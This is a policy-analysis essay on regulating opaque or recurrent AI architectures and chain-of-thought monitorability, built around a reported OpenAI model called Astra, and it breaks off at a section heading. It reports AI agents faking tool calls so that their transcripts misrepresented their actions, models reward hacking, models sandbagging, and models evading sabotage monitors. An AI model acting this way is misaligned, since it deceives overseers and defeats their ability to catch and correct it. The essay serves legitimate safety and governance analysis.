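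A company could test a looped transformer with one number of loops and later run it with another. In comments reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Ryan Greenblatt worries that the number of loops is a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now. Adding layers to an ordinary transformer makes training slower and more expensive, and the developer can't add more when running the model. With a looped transformer, a developer might train cheaply with a few loops and raise the number later with a little fine-tuning. Huginn, a research model, averaged 32 loops in training and could make use of 64 afterwards.

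The danger from loops depends on whether adding more of them remains worthwhile, and the published evidence is mixed. According to a research summary by the AI model Claude Fable, included in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, larger looped models have used fewer loops. The largest model in the summary, Loopie, from July 2026, has 20 billion parameters, compared with Huginn's 3.5 billion, and uses only two loops. If two or three loops are also the best use of computation in frontier models, the growth in the table won't come from looping. It could still come from designs that pass a hidden state from token to token, since their unreadable reasoning can continue for as long as they generate text.

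One participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* would ban only designs of this unbounded kind, and gives them roughly a 25% chance of becoming a problem. The same person thinks ordinary written reasoning is more likely to become unreadable, but the danger from unbounded designs could grow much faster. On this view, a ban is a precaution, and its value depends a lot on how much performance companies would give up by staying with readable designs.

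### Misbehaviour that nobody thought to test

The respondent's second argument is that sabotage tests cover only "a few specific behaviors that we already know to look for". Reading a model's reasoning can reveal things that no test was built to find. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Researchers have also found bugs in their own tests this way, and discovered that a model had detected that it was being tested.

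The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 is a better example. An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that runs a command, and its transcript records each call and the result. Some of OpenAI's agents faked such calls, so the transcript no longer matched what they had done. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* treats this as a new kind of threat, which the paper's author had not considered before the attack. Someone designing a sabotage test in June might well have left it out.

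Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, quotes Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank. Wildeford pointed to the investigators' reliance on written reasoning and called OpenAI's use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Greenblatt thinks agents capable of extensive hidden reasoning could have kept up a far more elaborate false record, with no sign of the plan in their text.

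But readable text did not prevent the attack. The argument only works if models keep revealing unexpected things in their text as they get better at controlling what they write. If a capable model can keep a plan out of its chain of thought, an architecture rule will preserve text that is no longer much use to a monitor. The argument also depends on researchers not yet being able to get the same information from a model's internal activations. The respondent accepts that this may change, and sees it as a benefit that a limit would give interpretability research more time.

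The respondent also mentions a view that hidden reasoning makes a model more likely to scheme, or covertly pursue its own goals. The respondent gives no mechanism or evidence for this, so it adds little to the case.

### Small steps

The report about Astra prompted another argument, which applies even if Astra itself is easy enough to monitor. Hashim explains that some researchers saw any deliberate loss of monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon". They wanted a norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance, which is hard to restore after a leading company has made an exception. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the lack of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face" (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). OpenAI responded that Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that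 the company had not intended this.

Competitors may copy the technique and take it further, a worry Kokotajlo raised with Pachocki. They would have commercial reasons to do so. Loops get more performance out of a model of a given size, and Kahn adds that hidden reasoning is harder to distil. Distilling means training a cheaper model on another model's output, which American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing with their models.

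The other worry is that OpenAI will compare each new model only with its last one. The top of the range Pachocki gave for Astra is twice GPT-4's depth. If Astra is at that depth and OpenAI doubles it with every generation, the next three models will be four, eight and sixteen times as deep as GPT-4. OpenAI could still describe each as within a factor of two of the one before. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to work out a robust way of faking its tool calls without writing anything down, but that ten or twenty times might be enough. Nobody has measured this in a frontier model.

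It's less clear that Astra set the precedent. Academics have studied looped transformers since 2023, and Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B are earlier examples from companies, though neither is a frontier model. It is also hard to say where the slippery slope begins, since an ordinary transformer can be as deep as a looped one and nobody calls that a breach of a norm. The best answer is that going from two loops to twenty is much easier than building an ordinary transformer ten times as deep. The precedent argument therefore depends, like the lock-in argument, on the disputed claim that many loops are worth running at frontier scale.

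Geoffrey Irving, another co-author of the 2025 paper, raises a different problem with settling for a cap on depth. He has been asking experts in circuit complexity, the study of what computations of limited depth can do, and so far they agree that the limit has to be very low to achieve much. He wrote that a limit in the hundreds is "a fake bound". If he is right, a rule that allowed twice GPT-4's depth might provide little safety, and a rule strict enough to help might also exclude ordinary models already in use.

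### A pledge, a law or a treaty

The respondent had in mind a pledge between companies. Companies could adopt one quickly, and engineers who know the designs could write it. There is some support for restraint inside OpenAI, where Pachocki has called for companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But a pledge doesn't bind a company that refuses to sign, and signatories can leave when a competitor gets ahead.

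A domestic law would bind every developer under a country's jurisdiction, including those that would refuse to sign a voluntary agreement. Legislators would have to define the banned design clearly enough for courts to apply the law, and give an agency the power to inspect models. Developers abroad could still use opaque designs, so the case for a national ban is stronger if most frontier developers are in one country or if those designs offer only a small advantage.

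A treaty could cover foreign competitors too. The most far-reaching proposal is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

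The draft also restricts research. Its Article VIII covers:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop
- methods of training across scattered sites, or of evading the compute limits
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

An international body would class each restricted activity as either Controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or Banned. Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The body could move the boundary as the technology changed. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

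Scher and colleagues would restrict research because a limit on computation alone would become less effective over time. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. They worry more about sudden jumps, and give the transformer architecture as an example. According to the same research, the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once.

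The article does not mention recurrence, latent reasoning or monitorability. A looped transformer would fall under the first item on the list if it made models much more capable or much cheaper to train, but a latent memory that made agents harder to monitor without making them more capable would not. Inspectors might still catch it, because they would check that permitted runs above 10²² operations used only approved methods, for example those on a whitelist. Regulators would then not need to define "opaque architecture", because any new design would be banned until they approved it. The same rule would also delay new designs that made models easier to monitor.

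Scher and colleagues also argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control how people run it as well as what people train. They concede that restricting research is controversial and that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist, so they also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. They base their case for the full agreement on the risk from superintelligence, and would want its limits on training even if every model reasoned in plain English.

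## The case for judging results instead of design

Evan Hubinger would leave the choice of architecture to the developer and test whether the finished model could get away with sabotage. Mikita Balesni, the respondent who prefers a rule on architecture, thinks such a test would come too late and miss too much. Both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, so neither dismisses readable reasoning, but they disagree about what a company should promise.

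### Could the model get away with it?

In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Hubinger writes that the most important argument in the risk reports companies publish about their models is that today's models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without an audit or a monitor catching them. That argument depends on readable reasoning, because models still have to plan such sabotage in writing and struggle to leave out the incriminating details.

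In Hubinger's view, hidden-state reasoning and training a model on its own chain of thought are bad almost entirely because they could make sabotage easier to hide. But some people expect interpretability, the study of a model's internal states, to let auditors read hidden reasoning. Others think supervising the chain of thought would lead models to write down more of their thinking. Hubinger replies that if either group is right, it should be able to show it in tests.

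He therefore proposes that companies use a model internally only if it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks unnoticed, even after testers make a serious effort to elicit its abilities. In a typical test, the model does an ordinary job while trying to complete a harmful side task in secret, and a monitor of about the same ability watches. The testers want to know whether the model could fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to. The monitor can use any interpretability technique that the company runs on its own agents in practice, but no others.

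Suppose a company passes if the monitor misses no more than 2% of sabotage attempts. Hubinger gives no figure, so this one and those below are invented to illustrate how his rule differs from a ban on hidden-state reasoning.

| Model | Attempts the monitor misses | Ban on hidden-state reasoning | Hubinger's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with readable reasoning | 1% | Allows it | Allows it |
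| Ordinary transformer whose reasoning has become gibberish | 20% | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Hidden-state model with good tools for reading its states | 1% | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Hidden-state model without such tools | 20% | Blocks it | Blocks it |

The two rules disagree about the middle rows, where Hubinger's seems to give the better answer if the test results are right. Looped models raise the same issue. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* sees no reason why a 32-layer model that runs twice should be harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. It speculates that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because both passes use the same weights, which limits what they can compute.

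A company that fails the test can strengthen its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure. The rule lets the company rely on either readable written reasoning or interpretability, but if one falls short, the company has to make the other work. Hubinger suggests a joint statement from the companies, a call for legislation, or a transparency requirement, and would probably not start with a full ban on models that fail.

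People at OpenAI have also called for rules about results. After Astra's release, Micah Carroll wrote that it was in everyone's interest to agree on "shared bounds for monitorability". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said on September 9 that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". Neither proposal would stop a company from adding loops to a model, which suits OpenAI because it has reportedly just done so.

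### How hard the model has to try

The result of a sabotage test depends on how much pressure the testers put on the model. The simplest method is to train the model on tasks like those in the test and reward it whenever it completes the sabotage without alerting the monitor. Hubinger thought in August that models would still fail after this training. He considers the method too strict in the long run, because it teaches a model to evade monitors in a way that its ordinary training never would. He would instead match the pressure that the model realistically gets in training. If a company's training puts some pressure on the chain of thought, the testers should apply a similar amount.

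To do that, the company has to know how much pressure there was. Anthropic has applied such pressure by accident, and a company that overlooked a similar mistake would also make its sabotage test too easy.

A model might also fail the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model can hide deliberate underperformance when testers tell it to. If Astra did this covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Training on the test tasks gives some protection, since a model that keeps failing earns no reward. Hubinger favours gentler elicitation for the long run, which would probably give less protection.

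Balesni expects companies to argue about these choices under pressure to release. He adds that a model's real work inside the company may look very different from the test. Hubinger replies that clear evidence of harm makes a design easier to withdraw, but this leaves open who decides whether the evidence is clear. An outside evaluator could set the amount of elicitation before anyone knows which model will pass.

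Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, did not see how the argument in the risk reports could still be valid, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both just had serious incidents that their auditing or monitoring failed to prevent. He acknowledged that the incidents looked more like failures of competence. A sabotage test can miss such failures, because a monitor that works well in the test doesn't help if the company doesn't run it or nobody acts on its alerts.

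OpenAI tried to account for this in one of its tests of Astra. It compared several monitors, including its everyday system and the priorities that staff give to that system's alerts. Without step-by-step guidance, Astra seldom evaded any of the monitors, except when only the most urgent alerts counted as detection. Whether Astra passes Hubinger's test might therefore depend on which alerts OpenAI follows up.

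### A cap on capability

The commenter williawa observed that the proposal is "somewhat of a capability cap" and does not specifically target neuralese. An ordinary transformer also gets better at unwritten reasoning as it grows, even if its developer never puts pressure on the chain of thought. At some point it might fail the test, and the company would have to leave its best model unused even though the design had not changed. Williawa liked this feature. The rule would limit the kind of growth that makes models harder to monitor, and nobody would have to write a legal definition of neuralese.

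Hubinger had already accepted in his proposal that the rule is in some sense a gate based on capability, but he said a company should always be able to get through it by improving its monitoring or undoing the harmful change. Balesni had thought that limits on capability would make an agreement between companies impossible. Hubinger persuaded him on that point, because a limit that rises as monitoring improves avoids the problem.

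But "always" is too strong, because undoing a change helps only if that change caused the failure. Korbak attributes Astra's loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence. If he is right, OpenAI could have restored monitorability only with a less capable model or a better monitor, and researchers can't promise to invent a better monitor by a given date. The rule could therefore keep a company from using a new model for months or longer.

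OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks something similar will happen without the rule. He wrote in September that he expects AI progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A company that takes this seriously would already hold back a model it couldn't monitor, so the rule would matter most for companies that would otherwise go ahead.

### Building on something fragile

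Other critics doubt that readable reasoning is a sound enough basis for any rule. During the dispute over Astra, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on social media that readable reasoning was bound to prove too fragile and was therefore "an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He thought the work to preserve it had been worthwhile, but he did not want legibility to become a principle because he believed strategies that depend on it would eventually fail.

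Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break something useful early, without a long-term replacement. Achiam answered that timing was not the only problem, and that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was a mistake. Shavit disagreed, pointing to research, much of it by OpenAI, on measuring when people can rely on a chain of thought.

There is good evidence that the technique is fragile. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a model's written reasons can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. According to Axios, Pachocki told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. The causes he has listed don't include architecture. If he is right, a law against hidden-state designs could take years to pass, and by then the text it protects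 could have lost much of its value for other reasons.

This is a stronger argument against a permanent law than against a pledge that companies could drop when it stopped being useful. It also doesn't show that opaque designs are safe. The Frontier Model Forum calls chain-of-thought monitoring fragile too, but recommends it as one layer of defence among several. Giving up a weak layer still weakens the whole defence unless something replaces it.

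Most people have interpretability in mind as the replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agreed with Achiam and wrote that companies must preserve the ability to monitor models, by whatever method. He predicted that within a year, tools for reading a model's internals would be at least as good as chain-of-thought monitors. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that strong tools would be ready so soon. He added that they could overtake chain-of-thought monitors just because written reasoning had become nearly useless for monitoring, which would not be reassuring.

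An Anthropic test gives reason to doubt that interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour. The researchers asked AI predictors whether a change to a situation would change what a model did. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also query the model's activations five times with one of three interpretability tools. The researchers chose tools that had already helped auditors investigate specially trained models, but none led to better predictions than the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictors.

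The tools were tested on predicting behaviour, and they might do better at catching sabotage. They might also add more when a model's transcript contains no readable reasoning, but only because the transcript would be less useful. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and said that losing it would be a major tragedy.

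If better tools arrive, a company under Hubinger's rule could start using a hidden-state model as soon as the model passed, whereas under a ban it would have to wait until someone lifted the ban. How much this matters depends on how soon the tools come, and the evidence so far doesn't suggest they are close.

### Rules that outlive their technology

A rule about technology can also go out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how this nearly happened with California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer before responding. Computation used after training had become an important source of ability, and the bill's threshold did not count it. The smaller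 o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below the threshold.

Even training computation is hard to define in law. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the computation used to produce synthetic training data, or to run experiments that didn't improve the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a regulated model that discovers a much more efficient architecture, which the company uses to train a new model with too little computation to reach the threshold. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the law should cover the new model because a regulated one helped to design it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a less familiar technical property could be even harder to define.

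A limit on hidden-state reasoning has the same weakness, because it is a proxy for what people care about, overseers' ability to catch misbehaviour. Suppose Congress banned such reasoning in 2027 and researchers learned to read hidden states more reliably than text in 2029. Companies would have to keep using the harder-to-monitor designs until Congress changed the law. The rule could also prove too loose if developers found an opaque technique its drafters had not foreseen.

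Legislators could reduce the problem by giving the rule an expiry date or letting an agency update it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that government lacks the technical expertise to update such rules well. An expiry date seems more promising for architecture, since Balesni defends his rule only for the current period of competition and partly to give interpretability research more time.

Rules about results also go out of date. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release can cover every tool a system might later use, since some of those tools don't exist yet. It recommends evaluating systems continuously in real use, more like how society supervises drivers and doctors. Hubinger's rule partly updates itself, because the monitor changes along with the company's practice. But someone still has to write harder sabotage tasks as models improve, and retest a model after the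 company gives it a new memory or new tools.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the rules' coverage on the developer than on a model's properties. For example, a law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They also point out that American law often regulates by company in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. California and New York already use a company's revenue to help decide which AI developers to cover, but combine it with a compute threshold.

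The duties would mostly concern how the company behaves. Some could still apply to models, but others would cover matters such as how the company protects algorithmic secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict these duties should be. They see the main purpose, at least for now, as helping the government and the public understand the risks before clearly dangerous abilities appear.

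Such a law would let a regulator examine a company's choice of architecture, among its other decisions, without either permitting or forbidding recurrence. A covered company planning a latent memory might have to explain how it would monitor its agents afterwards, even if the memory took almost no extra computation and the model had not yet reached a dangerous score on any test. The law's coverage wouldn't depend on a definition of latent memory. After the Astra report, Ball called for independent experts to scrutinise architectural decisions, which fits this approach, though by then he worked for one of the companies they would examine.

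A spending threshold is weakest against a small company with an unusually efficient design. A new architecture could let the company build a frontier model for less than the threshold while posing the same risks as a larger rival. Even if a regulator could see architectural decisions, it would still need a standard for judging them. The law might require the company to pass a sabotage test, limit its use of opaque designs, or just publish the reasons for its decisions.

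### Regulating the use

Use-based regulation governs what people do with a model and leaves its design to the developer. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that the law should punish people who commit fraud with AI just as it punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer. Lawmakers don't dictate how to make hammers, and the firm thinks they shouldn't base rules on "the math" used to build a model either. It says such rules would burden small developers without making criminals more accountable.

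An article in Tech Policy Press argues that rules about outcomes last longer than rules about tools, because legislation always lags behind technology. Its example is HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI systems handle patient data. Under this approach, a hospital could use a model with any number of loops as long as it protected its patients' records.

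Rules on use could still affect architecture indirectly. If a regulator required banks to explain every loan they refused, banks might prefer models with readable reasoning, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep reasoning readable. But a bank could satisfy the rule with an explanation that reads well but doesn't match how the model reached its decision, which is the problem Barez and colleagues describe.

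Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, citing the EU AI Act and American state bills modelled on it. The costs fall first on the businesses that use AI, which may then buy less of it.

The hammer comparison works well for fraud, where a person decides to commit the crime, but less well for the sabotage that worries Hubinger, where the model acts against its users' wishes. Courts could hold the company responsible afterwards, but they would need evidence of what happened, and an opaque model may leave less of it. A company can also use a model for its own research for months before any customer uses it. To cover that period, a law on use would have to treat the developer's own work as a regulated use and specify what the developer must show before starting, possibly through a sabotage test like Hubinger's.

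## The case for disclosure before limits

Balesni's ban and Hubinger's sabotage test both depend on facts that companies mostly keep private, such as how deep their models are and how well those models reason without writing. Some researchers want companies to publish these facts before anyone settles on a limit. Redwood Research published a detailed plan for this on September 10, 2026, nine days after The Information reported on Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, among the most alarmed critics of Astra's reported design, co-wrote the plan, but it sets no maximum depth and no penalty. It is meant to inform the debate about how much monitorability to give up for performance.

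### What companies would publish

Redwood Research wants regular reports that let outside scientists judge whether a company's designs allow much more complex reasoning without written steps. The main figure would be opaque serial depth, a measure introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because a company can report it without describing the design behind it. Each company would give the rough range of depths across its most capable models, including the deepest one in regular use. It could state them as multiples of the depth of a model whose weights are public. For example, using invented numbers, it might report 1.5 times for the model its staff use most and 6 times for an experimental one. An outside evaluator would confirm the figures, possibly just by interviewing employees.

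Measuring depth would miss some hidden communication, because agents that share parts of their KV caches could exchange a lot of information while adding very little depth. Redwood therefore also wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in hidden states, keep shared memories in that form, or receive parts of one another's caches. Sheffield and colleagues would add a question about distillation, because a shallow model trained on a deep model's output might inherit some of the deep model's dangers.

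Companies could also report how a new design changes no-CoT capability compared with overall capability. Suppose earlier models gained one point without written reasoning for every two points they gained overall, and a new design gains three for every two. The excess would suggest the design itself is moving reasoning out of the text. This comparison could have helped in the dispute over why Astra was harder to monitor.

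Companies would also share their evidence on how monitorability varies between designs and training methods. Ideally, the evidence would include stress tests, in which testers push a model to hide its reasoning. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. They would then publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new technique makes a near-frontier model much deeper.

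In the last part of the plan, a company would publish a policy explaining which designs it thinks could make models harder to monitor and what test results would convince it that a suspect design was harmless. It would also disclose how it trades performance against monitorability when it develops new architectures, and roughly what share of its research computing and staff it devotes to suspect designs.

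Companies have already done some of this voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed that in some of its reinforcement learning runs, the grading models had received the chains of thought of the models in training. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI has also published data on how capability without chain of thought rises as perplexity improves. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, called on all frontier companies to do the same. With such data from several companies, outsiders could better judge how much of a change came from a new architecture and how much from better pretraining.

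### Why the reports would cover prototypes

The plan covers every general-purpose model that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models the company never intends to release. For a report in December 2026, a model would be compared with the best public models of June 2026. The plan would exclude image generators and small experiments.

Redwood gives two reasons for including prototypes. Research on new architectures moves fast, and public understanding of their effects will fall behind if scientists only learn about finished products. It is also cheaper for a company to drop a design early in development than after building a product on it.

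The second reason partly answers Balesni's objection that nobody wins a fight over a model that already exists. A report on a prototype could start the argument before the company commits to its next large training run. But a prototype that meets the reporting threshold is already a large and expensive model. The investment figures could give an earlier warning. If a company moved a third of its research computing to latent reasoning, outsiders would know about the shift even while every model built that way was still too weak to report.

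A scheme based only on system cards would give less warning, since companies normally publish them when they release a model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five indicators that developers would add to their existing cards and safety evaluations, each quarter or with each release. Only one concerns architecture. The others measure whether the chain-of-thought text is legible and faithful, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much reading the text improves monitoring. These could reveal a decline in monitorability that architecture did not cause, which Redwood's depth figures would not show.

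### The norms companies already had

The industry had a norm on architecture before Astra. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, "all else equal", until interpretability offers similar insight. It also suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but makes its reasoning much harder to read.

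The brief has no measure of how much a design depends on written reasoning and no threshold for when the loss of that reasoning becomes too great. Companies don't have to report their architectures or let outsiders check them. The brief also leaves out latent memory and hidden messages between agents, though an agent could reason in plain English and still pass on its conclusions in a form nobody can read.

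The phrase "all else equal" also weakens the norm, because a company considers an opaque design only when it expects some advantage from it. If OpenAI, a founding member of the forum, added loops to Astra because they improved performance, it could still say that it had followed the brief. Redwood's plan would have required it to explain in advance how much extra performance would justify a given loss of monitorability.

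The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend publishing the chains of thought themselves, because public attention could push companies to train models to write reasoning that looks good. Davies and Bearman would avoid this problem by giving access only to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies.

### Matching the response to the cost

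A year before Redwood's plan, Delaney, Guest and Araujo examined what would come after disclosure. Their 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, treats the loss of readable reasoning as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept to monitorable designs, but each might abandon them for fear that a competitor will do so first. Delaney and colleagues argue that the right response depends on the size of the monitorability tax and how it compares with the benefit to society.

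| Situation | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Readable designs cost only a little more | Voluntary agreement between companies |
| The cost tempts companies to defect, but most competitors are in one country | Domestic law, or government purchasing rules |
| The cost is high enough that developers abroad could take the lead | International agreement |

Suppose a readable model costs 5% more to run than an opaque one of equal ability. Companies could probably absorb that if their competitors promised to use readable models too. At 50%, a company that broke its promise could undercut the others, so the promise would need to be legally enforced. If the cost were several times higher, a national law might just move the lead in AI to another country. And if the cost exceeded the benefit to society, there would be no good case for a promise or a law of any kind.

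Disclosure is a useful first step because nobody can measure well how much performance is lost by keeping a model readable until someone builds a strong opaque model and compares it with a readable one. Companies' internal prototypes are likely to provide the first good comparisons. Without reports on them, governments would have to choose between a pledge, a law and a treaty without knowing how large that loss is.

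IAPS would not wait for those figures before doing anything. Delaney and colleagues recommend three measures that make sense whatever the tax turns out to be:

- Developers should improve their tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards.
- Governments should build the capacity to verify compliance with future rules.
- Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to keep the present ones fail.

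The measure for governments fills a gap in Redwood's plan, which addresses only companies and their evaluators. If a government started hiring inspectors only after an alarming report in 2027, the design might be in wide use before anyone could enforce a rule. Governments could also build on reports that companies already have to give them. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a common standard for reporting on internal use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. A question about hidden reasoning would fit within that standard, so governments would not need a separate scheme.

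Moving to limits too soon also carries a risk. If companies agreed to avoid opaque designs and the agreement collapsed after three years, they might all put large amounts of computing into those designs at once, and abilities could jump dangerously. Disclosure doesn't create this risk because it doesn't hold the designs back, but that also means it doesn't provide the three-year delay.

### What disclosure can do by itself

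Davies and Bearman expect disclosure to reassure competitors. A company may be willing to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning, but not if it is the only one doing so. If independently checked reports show that its rivals have kept their models at a similar depth, it has less reason to abandon its own restraint. A verified report could also have made the argument about Astra much shorter, because Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 would have been an audited figure instead of a social media post replying to a leak.

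Disclosure also makes a decline in monitorability embarrassing for the developer. OpenAI reported a substantial decline for Astra and drew heavy criticism, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, who pressed Altman for a risk assessment, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Astra is a hard test of that pressure, though, because OpenAI published the figures on the day of release, when it had the most to lose by stopping. We don't know whether the same criticism of a prototype months earlier would have changed the company's plans.

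Reports also have to be comparable. Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three companies fully reported how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. For the other four indicators, all three gave only partial information, and their definitions and tests differed. A 10% failure rate at one company may therefore reflect better or worse performance than a 5% rate at another.

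Davies and Bearman let developers choose their own tests, partly to make it harder to train for a particular one. That flexibility makes results even harder to compare across companies. Redwood's depth figures should be easier to compare, because each company would also apply its own method to open-weight models. But if everyone focused on depth, a company could keep it low and move information through shared caches instead.

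### If the numbers rise steeply

Suppose a company reports in June that its deepest model is twice as deep as the reference model, and in December that it has a prototype 20 times as deep as the reference. In stress tests, monitors missed 4% of sabotage attempts by the older model and 25% by the prototype. Under Redwood's plan, the company would have to publish these results and let outside experts examine them, but it could then continue its work.

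Critics could show that the company had broken its word if it had promised not to scale up any design that raised the miss rate by more than five points, but not if it had promised only to weigh performance against monitorability case by case.

Competitors could respond to the report by negotiating a pledge, and legislators could pass a law, but perhaps not before the company trains its next model, which might happen within months. Some competitors might also copy the design. For six-monthly reports to prevent harm, someone has to decide beforehand what happens if the numbers are bad. A law might, for example, require a company to pass an outside review before it uses any model above a certain depth for its own research.

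Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind favour a similar approach in an essay that Davies and Bearman summarise. They would have developers show that a departure from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor. This could allow designs like DiffusionGemma, which an automatic limit on depth might block. Disclosure alone would let a company proceed even if it failed to show this.

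### Competitors will read the reports too

A public report on a new technique also gives rivals useful information. Even if it doesn't explain how to build a model, it can reveal that a design works at large scale, which may be the most expensive thing to find out.

| Information | What overseers learn | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Depth compared with an open-weight model | How much unwritten reasoning the design may allow | That very deep models are worth building |
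| Change in no-CoT capability compared with overall capability | Whether reasoning is moving out of the text | Roughly how much the new method helps |
| Share of research spending on opaque designs | What the company may build next | Which approach it finds promising |
| Full architecture | How the model works | How to copy it |

Disclosure could speed up the race that Redwood worries about. If one company reported a prototype with 20 times the usual depth and much better performance, others might start similar projects the next week. The reports would then have spread the technique before anyone had agreed to limit it.

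Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but argues that visibility into how they trade performance against monitorability is "strongly in the public interest". Under its plan, a company could limit what it gives away by publishing a depth figure without the design behind it, removing trade secrets from its evidence, and having an evaluator confirm the figure without seeing the architecture. Redwood doesn't estimate how much faster a technique might spread because of disclosure. In Astra's case, an official report would probably have done little harm, because the press had already named the technique and looped models were well known. Disclosure would be harder to justify for a technique that nobody outside the company knew about.

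Davies and Bearman are more cautious and would give details of the architecture only to qualified third parties. They rated 21 possible disclosures and gave architecture two out of five for how realistic it is that developers would agree to disclose it. They included it anyway because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while relying on it less, and people who see only the text may feel safer than they should.

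Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the evaluation group METR gets access much like an employee's and publishes its conclusions, while commercially sensitive details stay private. Davies and Bearman quote the company as saying it would "generally seek" to share architecture information highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no agreed minimum for what evaluators must see or report.

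Giving an evaluator confidential access protects the company's technique, but it does not reassure competitors, who never see the figures. The evaluator would at least have to publish how deep the company's models are compared with a known model, and whether they have become harder to monitor. Research spending may be better kept private, since it reveals a company's plans long before there is a model to assess. An evaluator could review that spending confidentially and announce only that work on opaque designs had grown sharply.

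## Does architecture determine whether a model can be monitored?

A rule on architecture would help most if a model's design largely determined how well people can monitor it. But monitorability could also fall because training discourages a model from writing certain things down, or because a more capable model can do the same work while writing less. These causes can combine, since a design that allows hidden reasoning matters more if training rewards leaving certain things out of the text. Most of the evidence that separates these causes comes from small models. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra come from a frontier model but mix all three causes.

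### How OpenAI measures monitorability

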